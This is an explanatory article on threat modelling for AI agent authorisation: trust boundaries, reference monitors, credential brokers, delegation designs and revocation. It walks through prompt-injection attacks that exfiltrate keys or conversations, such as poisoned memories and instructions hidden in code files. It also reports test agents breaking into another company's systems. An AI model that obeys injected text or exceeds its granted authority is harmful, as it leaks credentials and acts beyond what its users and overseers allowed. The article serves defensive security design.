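# Threat modelling for an agent authorisation kernel: trust boundaries between orchestrator, agent, broker, adapter and resource

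## The components of an agent's tool call and what a threat model assumes about each

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads a task, proposes a tool call such as "send this message" or "delete this file", receives the result and proposes the next call. An agent authorisation kernel is the small, trusted part of the system that decides whether a proposed call may take effect and enforces that decision. The term has no standard definition, but it echoes the "security kernel" of 1970s operating systems, which protected classified files from untrusted user programs. A threat model for an agent authorisation kernel specifies which components the kernel's designers trust, which adversaries they intend it to withstand, and what an attacker gains by taking over each component.

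Much of the recent design work concerns credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-held agent keys, describes what agents hold today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". These keys are within the agent's reach, anyone can copy them, and they work for whoever presents them. A key like this that stays valid between tasks is a standing credential. Several designs from 2026 remove standing credentials from the agent, and a threat model should show which attacks this eliminates and which it only moves to another component.

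### One call, five roles

An agent might post a weekly summary to a team's chat channel. The orchestrator, the software that starts agents and gives them work, launches the agent with an instruction to summarise the week's tickets and post the result. The agent fetches the tickets, drafts the summary and proposes a call to post it to the channel. The broker holds the credential for the chat service or can mint a new one. Once a policy check has passed, the broker either releases the credential or itself applies it to the request. The adapter translates the call into the web request that the chat service expects. It is often a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The resource, here the chat service, checks the credential against its own access rules and publishes the message.

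| Role | Sees | Holds | Can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | the task, the list of tools, the agents' results | the power to start agents and fill their context | the task, the available tools, the route a call takes |
| Agent | the task, every ticket, every tool result | whatever lies within reach of its process | the text, the channel name, the number and order of calls |
| Broker | the proposed call, the caller's identity, the policy | the chat credential, or the key that mints it | whether the call proceeds, and with how much authority |
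| Adapter | the arguments, the reply and, in some designs, the credential | the translation code, sometimes a credential of its own | the final request, and the result that the agent reads |
| Resource | a web request and a credential | the channel, its history and its access list | anything stored in it |

The agent is difficult to model because it reads text that strangers may have written and also chooses the call's arguments. By contrast, the chat service receives only a valid credential and a message, with no information about Fridays or tickets. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a call often crosses an orchestrator, a gateway and a downstream service, and that the original caller's identity is not visible beyond the first point where the encrypted connection ends.

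These five are roles, and one program may play several. A script on a developer's laptop can run the model, read the chat key from its environment and send the web request, which makes it the agent, broker and adapter. This arrangement is common. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks guide developers to keep keys as unencrypted environment variables. Other combinations are deliberate. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is also the policy enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks a request. When two roles share a process, no boundary separates them, so an attacker who compromises one also controls the other.

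### Building the threat model

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, addressed the threats before the design. For the weekly post, threat modelling starts with a list of assets: the chat credential, the contents of the tickets, the channel that colleagues rely on, and the record of who posted what. The next step is to set security goals for protecting them: the agent must not post outside the team's channel, text from a restricted project must not appear in the summary, and nobody should be able to post with the agent's authority after the task ends.

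Trust boundaries are the points where data or requests pass between components that deserve different degrees of trust. There are several sensible ways to draw them. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* draws four, based on who is communicating: human to agent, agent to agent, agent to tool, and agent to the platform that builds and deploys software. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) draws them based on where content came from and how long it lasts. It separates the user's own instructions from content met at runtime, trusted execution channels from external tools, and memory for one task from memory that survives between sessions. This second approach makes it easier to spot threats such as a poisoned ticket that the agent saves as a "team preference", which the first can easily miss.

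The threat model must also name its adversaries, assumptions and exclusions. Assumptions are conditions that the designers rely on but do not defend, and exclusions are attacks that they do not try to stop. *AgentKernel* (2026) assumes that nobody has stolen the signing key of its agent registry, and concedes that a theft would be catastrophic because the thief could forge any agent's identity. It excludes physical attacks, compromise of the host's operating system kernel, and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or power use.

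A component is "trusted" if the security claim fails when the component fails, regardless of how well it is written. The trusted computing base is the set of all such components, so each addition creates another way for the claim to fail. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats as trusted the platform, the proxy that checks calls, the connector to the outside service, the owner of the data policy and the backend. If that connector had a bug that swapped two channel names, the summary would reach the wrong readers even though the policy check was correct.

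A published list of trusted components can also be too short. *Faramesh* (2026) names three: the code that puts actions into a standard form, the decision engine and the log. It also assumes that execution endpoints obey the engine's decisions. An endpoint that ignored a refusal would break the guarantee, so endpoints belong on the list by the definition above. *AGATE* (2026) is more explicit. It counts its adapters as trusted, and also the host components that deliver approvals and protect the policy. It warns that leaving the rest of the harness (the software around the model) off the list does not remove the dependence on those host components.

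Designers disagree about how far to trust the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, places the model's weights and system prompt inside the trusted computing base, but calls the model an untrusted code generator whose outputs need checking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, assumes nothing about the model's behaviour or its resistance to manipulation. One can reconcile the two, since swapping the weights is a different attack from fooling the model, but the position paper's approach is safer for an authorisation kernel. If the kernel checks every call properly, the agent should be unable to post outside its channel, whatever weights it runs on.

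Human operators raise the same difficulty. *Agent libOS* (2026) counts the operator as trusted when they accept an approval, so a careless approval is a failure of the trusted base. *Faramesh* leaves privileged operators outside its trusted base and lists misuse by them as a non-goal. Neither design protects the channel from an administrator who wants to misuse it.

### Three requirements for the checking component

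Anderson was concerned with a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run arbitrary programs on a shared computer. The answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. An agent corresponds fairly well to that program. Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, that it be tamper-proof, and that it be small enough for someone to make sure that its analysis and tests are complete.

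A corollary of the first requirement, Anderson wrote, is that programs exempt from the check are part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements. A scheduler that sends its own status messages straight to the chat service is therefore trusted, even if the diagram does not show it as trusted. An agent with a command line is worse, because it can ignore the posting tool and contact the chat service directly. *Kairos* (2026) objects that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls see only the actions that an agent declares. It places its own monitor lower, at the host's input and output. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims complete mediation for a proxy called ARM because ARM is the only path between the model's client and the tool server. This claim depends on the deployment, since one extra network route would make it false.

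If an agent lacks a credential, some requests that bypass the monitor will still fail. For example, an agent with no chat key can still send a request directly to the chat service, but the service will refuse it. This helps only with resources that require a credential. A public web form would accept the same text from anyone.

Configuration can defeat the first requirement too. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, and that rules that match on names can miss a tool registered under an unexpected name.

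To resist tampering, ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and the agent cannot change its rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted base, so any interface the model can reach must withstand hostile input, just as an operating system must withstand input from a hostile process. *If Agents Were Angels* requires a request pending approval to wait on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, since an agent that could write to that channel could approve its own request.

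An attacker can tamper with an agent without changing its code. The position paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which text from an untrusted document or website entered the "Memories" feature, which the app presumably treated as the user's own preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server. An agent that runs weekly and remembers last week's instructions has the same kind of store.

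Anderson rejected the Honeywell system GCOS III as a reference monitor partly because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. *Tether* (2026) reports that many production agent harnesses use a second language model as a judge to review commands before execution. The judge's size is a problem too, but its lack of a specification is a bigger one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that nobody has written down which actions the judge should allow after which histories, so nobody can prove that it allows the right ones. A judge may still catch a good deal, and the paper accepts models as one layer among several, but the security claim should not rest on that layer.

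The other approach is formal proof. *Agenra* (2026) checks calls with a compiled core whose functions have proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This is close to what Anderson wanted, but the compiler and runtime must still be trusted, and the application must supply correct descriptions of its tools and correct labels for its data sources. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. If the weekly agent looks up the team's channel by name, a corrupted directory could cause the summary to go elsewhere even though all the proofs still hold.

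Anderson's concept also assumes positive identification of every user, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Identification is probably the hardest of these to carry over, because the caller is now a program that writes its own messages. In *If Agents Were Angels*, the platform attaches the registered agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments the agent controls.

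### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, including a bad one. The classic guide to writing a good policy is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, states that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The weekly job needs to read one project's tickets and post one message to one channel. It does not need to read private messages, create channels or delete anything.

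The weekly job is an easy case because somebody can write down its needs in advance. The general case is harder, as Bucci, Caballero and colleagues explain in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Conventional software spells out how it will do a task, while an agent works that out as it goes, so the least set of privileges it needs changes along the way. Asking the user for each new permission works for a while, but then the user starts clicking OK without much thought and eventually grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions.

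A program with sensible privileges can still use them on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

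Hardy concluded that the compiler carried authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking for forbidden names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and the list would have needed revision whenever somebody added one. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when the compiler later received the licence.

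An adapter can fail in exactly the same way. Suppose it serves every team in the company and so holds a chat token for the whole workspace. A junior employee, who may post only to the team channel, asks the weekly agent to post to company announcements. The agent passes on the channel name, the adapter attaches its own token, and the chat service accepts the post because the token is valid. Bucci and colleagues trace the fault to the separation of designation (which channel) from permission (the right to post). Hardy's remedy was to join them in a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's authority over the object it names. If the employee's request has to arrive with a capability for the team channel, the adapter doesn't need to use its wider authority. The capability doesn't restrict the content of the message, though, so a false summary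 can still be posted.

### Who might attack the weekly post

A false summary usually comes from prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A model receives its task and the tickets as one stream of tokens, with no reliable mark of which parts are commands. Developers have tried delimiters, special training and filters, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently got round them. For an authorisation kernel, it seems wise to assume that some injections will succeed and to ask what the agent can do afterwards.

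The author of injected content is only one of the adversaries to consider:

- The author of injected content controls a ticket, a document or a tool result. This person needs no access to the model's internals and no foothold in the trusted base, and can influence both the text and the destination of the post.
- A malicious user has a legitimate account and asks the agent for something that the account alone would not permit. This is Anderson's adversary, and the confused deputy is the natural tool.
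- A hijacked sub-agent sends poisoned results back to the agent that delegated work to it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats messages from sub-agents as data that can never authorise anything, and *Delegation Without Trust* confines a hijacked agent to the narrowed grant that reached it down the delegation chain.
- A malicious adapter can change the message after the policy check, report a success that never happened, or copy any credential that passes through it. Some adapters have more to steal than that: *Agent libOS* notes that an MCP server started as a local program runs as native code under the host's account.
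- A token thief has copied a credential from a log, a file or the agent's context, and has no further need of the agent.
- A compromised broker, or a dishonest operator of one, can issue authority for any resource whose keys it holds. Many threat models exclude this case. *Bounded Agents*, for instance, states that its adversary cannot compromise the decision point, the enforcement point or the key management.
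- A model may exceed its task without outside prompting. *If Agents Were Angels* observes that even a cooperative agent can wander beyond its assignment because the credential allows it.

The last of these has already happened. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was testing internally, with reduced safeguards, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

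The kernel checks the call itself, so it makes little difference whether a bad call comes from a prompt injection in a ticket or from the model overstepping its task. However, a model that oversteps or has been hijacked can act only through the running agent, while an attacker with a copied key can act without it.

### What a standing credential adds

Suppose the Friday agent holds a static key to the chat workspace, and a planted instruction makes it reveal the key. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read API keys from a configuration file and send them to an attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before many network commands, but not before the one the attack used.

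A stolen chat key is not limited to the agent's task. The task required only one message in one channel, but the key gives access to everything the account can reach, perhaps including years of history. It also works from another machine and after the task ends, until somebody notices and revokes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that possession of a static key is enough to gain access, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised runtime. A static key also cannot record the purpose of the task, the person behind it or how long the key should be valid.

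Each of these powers calls for a different remedy. A narrow scope confines the credential to one channel, and a short lifetime makes it expire with the task. A sender-constrained token is useless on the thief's laptop because using it requires proof of a private key or identity held by the rightful party. One remedy does not replace another, so a token that expires in five minutes but covers the whole workspace can still be used to post to company announcements. Workload identity, a short-lived cryptographic identity that a platform issues to a running process, shows the chat service which process is calling but not for which user or task. *Authorization Architectures* concludes that no single type of credential is sufficient.

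A broker can supply the combination and keep the key out of the agent's process, so an injected instruction can no longer extract a key that remains valid after Friday's job. The agent was badly placed to guard that key; Bucci and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet trust a language model to withstand a sufficiently clever request for its private key.

The hijacked agent can still misuse Friday's job by posting a false summary to the right channel, at the right time and through the proper check. It may also leak secrets. *If Agents Were Angels* describes how a reading tool can place a secret in the model's context, after which an ordinary post sends it out. The broker is also a better target than the laptop script, which exposed one team's key, because a broker that serves forty teams holds the keys of all forty. Its blast radius, everything an attacker can reach after taking it over, grows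 with each team that joins.

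## Delegation from an orchestrator to sub-agents: three authorisation designs

The weekly post becomes harder to control once several agents share the job. Suppose an orchestrator driven by a language model splits the work between a reader, which fetches the tickets, and a poster, which writes to the team's channel. Each sub-agent needs part of the authority that the team lead gave the orchestrator. The orchestrator could simply pass its own token to both. The reader could then post and the poster could read tickets, so an attacker who took over either one through an injected instruction would gain the authority of the whole job.

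*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, VotalAI, August 2026) proposes a rule for judging such systems on the assumption that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. Under this rule, a system is well governed only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential outside the workload the credential belongs to, and leaves a record that traces its actions back to it.

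### What the rule trusts and what it guards against

Dantuluri and Sundi trust the identity provider, token issuer and policy enforcement points to work correctly, and the platform to authenticate each running workload reliably. They do not trust any agent's model, including the orchestrator's. The attacker can watch and replay network traffic and copy credentials out of a compromised agent or tool, but cannot break cryptography or take over the authorisation infrastructure, so a compromised broker is out of scope.

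Within those limits they consider four adversaries: a confused deputy, a token thief, an agent driven by injected text to request a wider scope or call a tool outside its task, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

From these they derive eight requirements. The last column of the table gives their rating of MCP's authorisation specification.

| Requirement | In the weekly job | MCP specification |
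|---|---|---|
| Provenance | signatures connect the poster's token to the team lead's grant | partial |
| Attenuation | the poster's token allows no more than the orchestrator's | absent |
| Sender-constrained credentials | the poster's token fails on any other workload | partial |
| Short lifetime | the token expires soon after the job | provided |
| Rotation | keys and secrets change automatically | partial or absent |
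| Revocation | cancelling a grant quickly reaches every enforcement point | partial or absent |
| Audit | the log ties each post to a delegation chain and reveals tampering | partial or absent |
| Enforcement outside the model | infrastructure decides whether the post proceeds | partial |

The last requirement supports all the others. If the model decides what it may access, whoever hijacks the model makes that decision.

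### Testing four frameworks

As a baseline, Dantuluri and Sundi built a runtime in which one broad bearer token passes unchanged from the main agent to every sub-agent and tool, and the model judges its own actions. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the runtime had none of the eight controls. How closely real frameworks resemble this baseline is a more informative question.

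They answered that question differently for each framework. For LangGraph 1.2.10, they ran a real compiled workflow but replaced the model with a script that issued the attacker's calls, to see whether the tools executed. A script is a fair substitute because the test concerns what the framework allows, not how easily a model is misled. For CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, they inspected the code that executes tools but did not run an attack. For MCP, they read the specification dated 28 July 2026.

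LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements in their default configurations. They lack an authorisation layer, though none is presented as an authorisation system and a developer can add one. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which similarly found that LangChain and LangGraph do not, by default, recheck each call with its actual arguments before executing it.

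MCP did better because each token names the server it is meant for, so a stolen token can't be used at a different one. But MCP has no mechanism for narrowing authority as one agent delegates to another. Its ratings need some caution, because one of the paper's tables rates rotation and revocation as partial and audit as absent, while another reverses all three. The ratings are judgements from reading a specification, and Dantuluri and Sundi invite readers to check them.

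### One delegation, hop by hop

Their own answer is a broker of about 160 lines of Python. Applied to the weekly job, it would work like this:

1. The platform gives the orchestrator, the reader and the poster separate workload identities, in the style of SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software.
2. The team lead signs in, and the orchestrator receives a capability token that permits reading one project's tickets and posting to one channel.
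3. The orchestrator presents this token and asks for one that the poster can use. The broker checks that the token belongs to the orchestrator's workload. It then mints a new token that permits only the post, works only for the poster's identity and expires soon.
4. The poster sends its call through the broker. The broker checks the signature, the revocation status, the caller's identity and every restriction in the token, then logs the delegation chain. No model takes part in the decision.
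5. If somebody revokes the orchestrator's token, the broker also stops accepting the tokens derived from it.

The attenuation happens in step 3. If C₀ is the set of actions the team lead granted and Cₙ is the set available after n hops, the broker ensures that Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀. Restrictions can be added but never removed, because the broker signs the whole token with a secret and any edit breaks the signature. The signature is an HMAC, which uses the same secret for signing and checking, so any other component able to verify these tokens could also forge them.

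The exchange follows an existing internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which defines a request in which a client presents a token for the person it represents and receives a new token for a named service. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) gives a simple version for agents. The client gives "Token A" to an identity provider and receives "Token B", which is for a different target service, has a narrower scope and expires sooner. Token B still names the original user and records the client as the party acting for that user.

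The standard leaves much of this protection to whoever deploys it. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting the scope but do not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. A request that lists several scopes and several services is a request for every scope at every service. If an orchestrator needs to read tickets and post to chat, and requests "read" and "write" for both services, it has also requested permission to edit tickets. The standard also lets a server skip authenticating the client, though Jones and colleagues warn that anyone holding a stolen token could then trade it for others.

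The standard also requires the receiving service to ignore any earlier actors listed in a token when deciding on access. The chat service could therefore see that a request had passed through a suspicious agent and still have no standard way to refuse it for that reason. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for preserving and validating the path. A later version, issued in June 2026, is still a draft. Another draft from the same month, IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), addresses how to keep the user's original intent while constraining each agent further down the chain. For now, a designer who wants these properties has to build them on top of the standard, as Dantuluri and Sundi did.

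Their broker has to take part in every hop, which could slow down a system that constantly creates sub-agents. *CAPMAS* (2026) avoids this bottleneck with macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. But because the issuer isn't involved in delegation, a hijacked orchestrator could hand over its macaroon without adding any restrictions. The sub-agent would then have the orchestrator's full authority, although it still couldn't exceed it.

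The broker can verify that a posting sub-agent's token is no wider than the orchestrator's, but this check cannot detect that the sub-agent has no need to read tickets. Unless the broker gets each sub-task's requirements from a source other than the orchestrator, a hijacked orchestrator can request its full grant for every sub-agent. It can also read all the project's tickets, post any text to the team's channel and give its sub-agents false instructions. It cannot reach a second channel or another project, because those were never in the team lead's grant.

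### What the broker's evaluation measured

The broker blocked all four adversaries. Dantuluri and Sundi then tried 11 attacks on its design, including stripping a restriction from a token, exchanging a token for a wider one and using the child of a revoked token, and all of them failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. An attacker who stole the secret could mint any token, but the chance of guessing a valid HMAC signature without it is negligible, so this last test mainly shows that the code has no gross error in how it reads tokens.

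Dantuluri and Sundi measured blast radius, the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could reach, by simulating 2,000 delegations in a synthetic environment of 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent reached all 8,100 with a shared bearer token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks that the simulation handed out. If the grants had averaged 400 actions, a perfectly working broker would have produced a figure of 400. Dantuluri and Sundi accept that the ratio depends on how the simulation was set up, and they put more weight on the fact that reach under the broker stays the same as the environment grows. That is a real benefit, but the simulation doesn't show how narrow grants would be in a working company.

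On a laptop, each authorisation took about 2.6 microseconds and each token exchange about 5.4. These figures exclude network calls between the agent, the broker and the resource. In a deployment with a separate broker, authorisation would probably take milliseconds, which is still short compared with a model call that takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

The claim that the broker blocks the confused deputy holds only for misuse that falls outside the grant. Dantuluri and Sundi define this adversary as an authorised agent that uses its authority in a way nobody intended. The broker checks whether a call lies within the grant, but it has no information about intentions. If a ticket leads the poster to write to the company announcements channel, the broker refuses the call. If the ticket leads it to post a false summary to its own channel, every check passes.

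The evaluation shows that token binding fails when the simulated attacker can present the victim's workload identity as well as the stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi reasonably report this as an assumption of the design, since any sender-constrained token fails if the attacker also takes the key or identity it depends on. An attacker who can run code inside the poster's workload may not need to steal anything.

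The experiment also used no live model, and the broker is not yet connected to any of the four frameworks. The broker handles abstract pairs of tools and resources, so a real enforcement point would have to translate each tool call correctly into such a pair. The code is not public, so others cannot repeat the tests. VotalAI also sells a related product called LLM Shield, so the authors have a commercial interest in the gap they describe. The product meets the requirements differently. It narrows authority through roles and attributes, and relies on customers' identity providers for token binding, key rotation and revocation. The demonstration broker's measurements therefore do not apply to the product.

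### Who writes the first grant

Narrowing permissions at each delegation gives little protection if the first grant is too broad. When the team lead types "summarise this week's tickets and post the result", some component has to turn that request into a list of permissions. If the orchestrator does this after reading a ticket that contains malicious instructions, it may grant itself more permissions than the task needs.

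*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted adapter, rather than the orchestrator, to convert the user's task into the first capability. "Task adapter" is a clearer name, since this component is not an MCP-style adapter. The orchestrator may only propose actions and delegations, and a reference monitor outside the model accepts or rejects each proposal.

A grant in DelegateGuard is a tuple, G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. Its parts are the holder h, the purpose p, the data labels L that the holder may carry, the permitted operations O, the permitted destinations or "sinks" S, the remaining delegation depth d, and a bit r that records revocation. The monitor permits an action only if all of these conditions hold:

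- the agent proposing the action is the grant's holder;
- the action's purpose falls within p;
- its operation is in O, its data labels are a subset of L and its sink is in S;
- nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it.

A child grant must stay within its parent's purpose, labels, operations and sinks. Its depth must also be smaller than its parent's, so every delegation chain must end.

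Tran-Truong and colleagues illustrate this with a confidential contract. A user asks for a summary, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a malicious instruction to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The orchestrator's grant allows it to send results only to the user or to internal destinations, so it can let the worker reply to the user. If it tries to add the outside address, the monitor rejects the delegation before the worker acts.

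They tested the monitor on 45 attacks, which combined five office workflows, three places to hide an injection and three kinds of violation. It blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As they acknowledge, any monitor that implemented the rules would get this result by construction. They also gave injected instructions to two small open models to find out how often enforcement would be needed. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. A more capable model might propose fewer, but the monitor's decision on any given proposal would be the same.

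The more useful experiment kept the monitor fixed and added mistakes to the task adapter's output. With a minimal grant, no attacks succeeded. When the adapter added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, and the other 15 failed only because they used revoked grants. Several other mistakes, such as omitting permission to transmit data, blocked legitimate work but let no attacks through. The task adapter is a small component, but one unnecessary sink in its output can undo most of the protection. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend asking the user, or applying an organisational rule, before adding any new external sink to a grant.

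A hijacked orchestrator in DelegateGuard cannot create a first grant or enlarge the one it has. It can still send any permitted data to any permitted sink, and it can pass nearly all of its authority to a worker, since reducing the depth by one is enough to satisfy the rule. The tuple does not limit how many actions an agent takes or how many workers it starts, so an orchestrator with permission to reply to the user could reply a thousand times.

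### Misuse inside the grant

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a whole class of monitors shares the weakness that Dantuluri and Sundi's broker has with false summaries. These monitors decide from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, without using the content or amount of the data. If such a monitor permits an agent to send a harmless message to a sink that outsiders can read, and the agent replaces the message with a secret but changes nothing else, the monitor must permit that too because its inputs are the same.

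Their experiments show the same boundary. In a longer test with Qwen2.5-7B, in which agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data without the monitor and 9 of 45 with it. All nine were code reviews, where the agent had permission to publish a comment that outsiders could see and could include details of an undisclosed vulnerability in it. In a further set of 84 attacks on workflows with visible sinks, 36 succeeded, but none did when the same sinks were internal.

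The monitor could refuse to let anything labelled "embargoed" into a public comment, but this protects the data only if the labels are reliable. In the intended design, the connector that fetches the data attaches the label and an agent cannot remove it. In the tests against an adversary who stayed within the grant, however, the monitor relied on the labels that the untrusted agent declared for its own action. An agent that declares no labels passes the label check, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A working deployment would have to track labels through each summary and rewrite, which the prototype assumes but does not do.

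A content filter is an obvious complement to the capability rules. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried one that blocked every message containing a secret marker. It stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, which needed to deliver confidential material to the right person. Neither the capability rules nor the filter specified which readers may receive which confidential content, so someone has to decide that. In the weekly job, the problem is mild if only the team can read the channel and serious if outside contractors have joined it.

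DelegateGuard still provides more protection than a list of permitted tools. The list performed as well as DelegateGuard on leaks through visible sinks, but it allowed all five attempts to act after cancellation and all five attempts to send the wrong data through a permitted tool. DelegateGuard refused all ten, although it relies on accurate labels to refuse the five involving wrong data.

### Keys that the orchestrator never holds

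Designers also disagree about where enforcement should run. In Red Hat's design, the orchestrator platform enforces policy that outside systems set. This can work if the platform's checking code runs in a separate process from the model that plans the work, since *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns against treating that model as an inherently trusted decision-maker.

*AgentKernel* treats the orchestration layer as untrusted, along with the model and the application code. A separate local kernel holds each agent's private key, and the orchestrator requests signatures from it through a handle that does not expose the key.

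Creating a sub-agent is also a request to the kernel, much as a program asks an operating system to start a process. Each agent has a signed identity card that defines S_max, the set of everything it may ever do. The kernel checks that the child's set fits inside the parent's, enforces a maximum depth and issues the child a card that expires no later than the parent's. For each action it then calculates S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx, the overlap between what the developer declared, what the operator allowed and what the current context permits. A careless operator therefore cannot grant the poster anything beyond the developer's signed limit, but that limit offers little protection if it covers every channel in the workspace.

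The identity card describes the agent, whereas DelegateGuard's first grant describes the user's task. An orchestrator that handles deployments on Monday and the weekly post on Friday may have a card that covers both. Only the context term can remove the deployment rights on Friday, so their removal depends on how well that part of the policy is written.

A hijacked orchestrator under AgentKernel can start sub-agents, use any tool within its effective permissions and have the kernel sign its requests. The signatures are genuine and the log correctly attributes the actions to the orchestrator, which helps an investigator but does not stop the actions. The kernel also filters incoming text and may use a language model to check whether an action fits the user's goal. These layers could catch a false summary that a pure capability check would miss. However, they also add models to the trusted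 computing base, as acknowledged in the discussion of AgentKernel's limitations. Nobody has yet measured how well the layers withstand attack.

For tools that run on the local machine, AgentKernel adds a check inside the host's operating system. Before a tool starts, the kernel lists the files and network addresses it may use and installs the list through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs within the operating system. Processes that the tool starts inherit the same limits, so a sub-agent cannot escape its grant by calling a permitted tool that secretly launches a forbidden program. Like any reference monitor, the scheme fails if there is a route around it, such as an old chat key in a configuration file. AgentKernel relies on the deployer to remove such routes.

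AgentKernel has the broadest aims of the three designs but the least supporting evidence. It has no published attack tests comparable to those for DelegateGuard or Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, and the machine-checked proofs of its guarantees are left to future work. Its delegation argument is sound in theory, since authority cannot grow along the chain if the kernel checks every subset relation and nothing bypasses the kernel, but it is an open question whether an implementation meets both conditions.

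### Cancelling a chain

If the team lead notices a strange message and cancels the weekly job, the orchestrator stops, but the poster may already have a token and another message in its queue. In the token exchange standard, Jones and colleagues specify that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and they leave it to each implementation whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one. A broker that did only what the standard requires could cancel the orchestrator's token while the poster's continued to work.

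When a grant is revoked, all three designs also revoke its descendants. DelegateGuard marks every descendant as revoked, and also checks all of a grant's ancestors whenever an agent tries to act. Its prototype has no expiry times, however, so a forgotten grant stays valid indefinitely. Dantuluri and Sundi's short-lived tokens and AgentKernel's limit on a child's lifetime provide a fallback if nobody revokes a grant or the revocation message is lost.

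*AgentCap* (2026) describes a particularly strict procedure in which each delegating agent signs the grant it passes on. The verifier works back from the token in use to the first one, checking the signature, the narrowing and the revocation status at each hop. It never relies on a stored result from an earlier check. This prevents a poster from acting on an approval from a few minutes ago without rechecking it, but the work grows with the length of the chain, and the verifier needs current revocation data every time.

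Current data is easy to obtain when one process keeps the whole table of grants, as in DelegateGuard, but harder to obtain when agents run on several machines or in several companies. *AgentKernel* describes revocation as atomic, so that a parent and all its descendants lose their authority at once. A machine that has lost its connection cannot receive revocations made elsewhere, so it must either refuse every call until the connection returns or accept some calls that it should refuse. Refusing is the better choice for an agent that writes a weekly summary, but may not be for one that keeps a hospital system running.

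*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that delegation chains can also branch and merge, so they do not always form a tree. If two orchestrators have each given the reader access to the same tickets, cancelling one job leaves the other grant in force, and a hijacked reader can keep reading them. To stop it completely, the operator has to find and revoke every grant it holds, or revoke its workload identity.

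## Claude Managed Agents: keeping credentials out of the code sandbox

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. The customer chooses a model, a prompt and a set of tools, and Anthropic provides the loop, the containers and the storage. It launched in public beta in April 2026 and is still in beta, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. The service is designed to prevent code written by the model from ever reading a credential, which is a narrower aim than DelegateGuard's of deriving a minimal grant from each task.

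### From one container to three components

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, describes an earlier version in which everything ran in one container. This was convenient because file edits went straight to the container's operating system and nobody had to design interfaces between services. But the code that Claude wrote ran beside the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to inject an instruction that persuaded Claude to read its own environment variables. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

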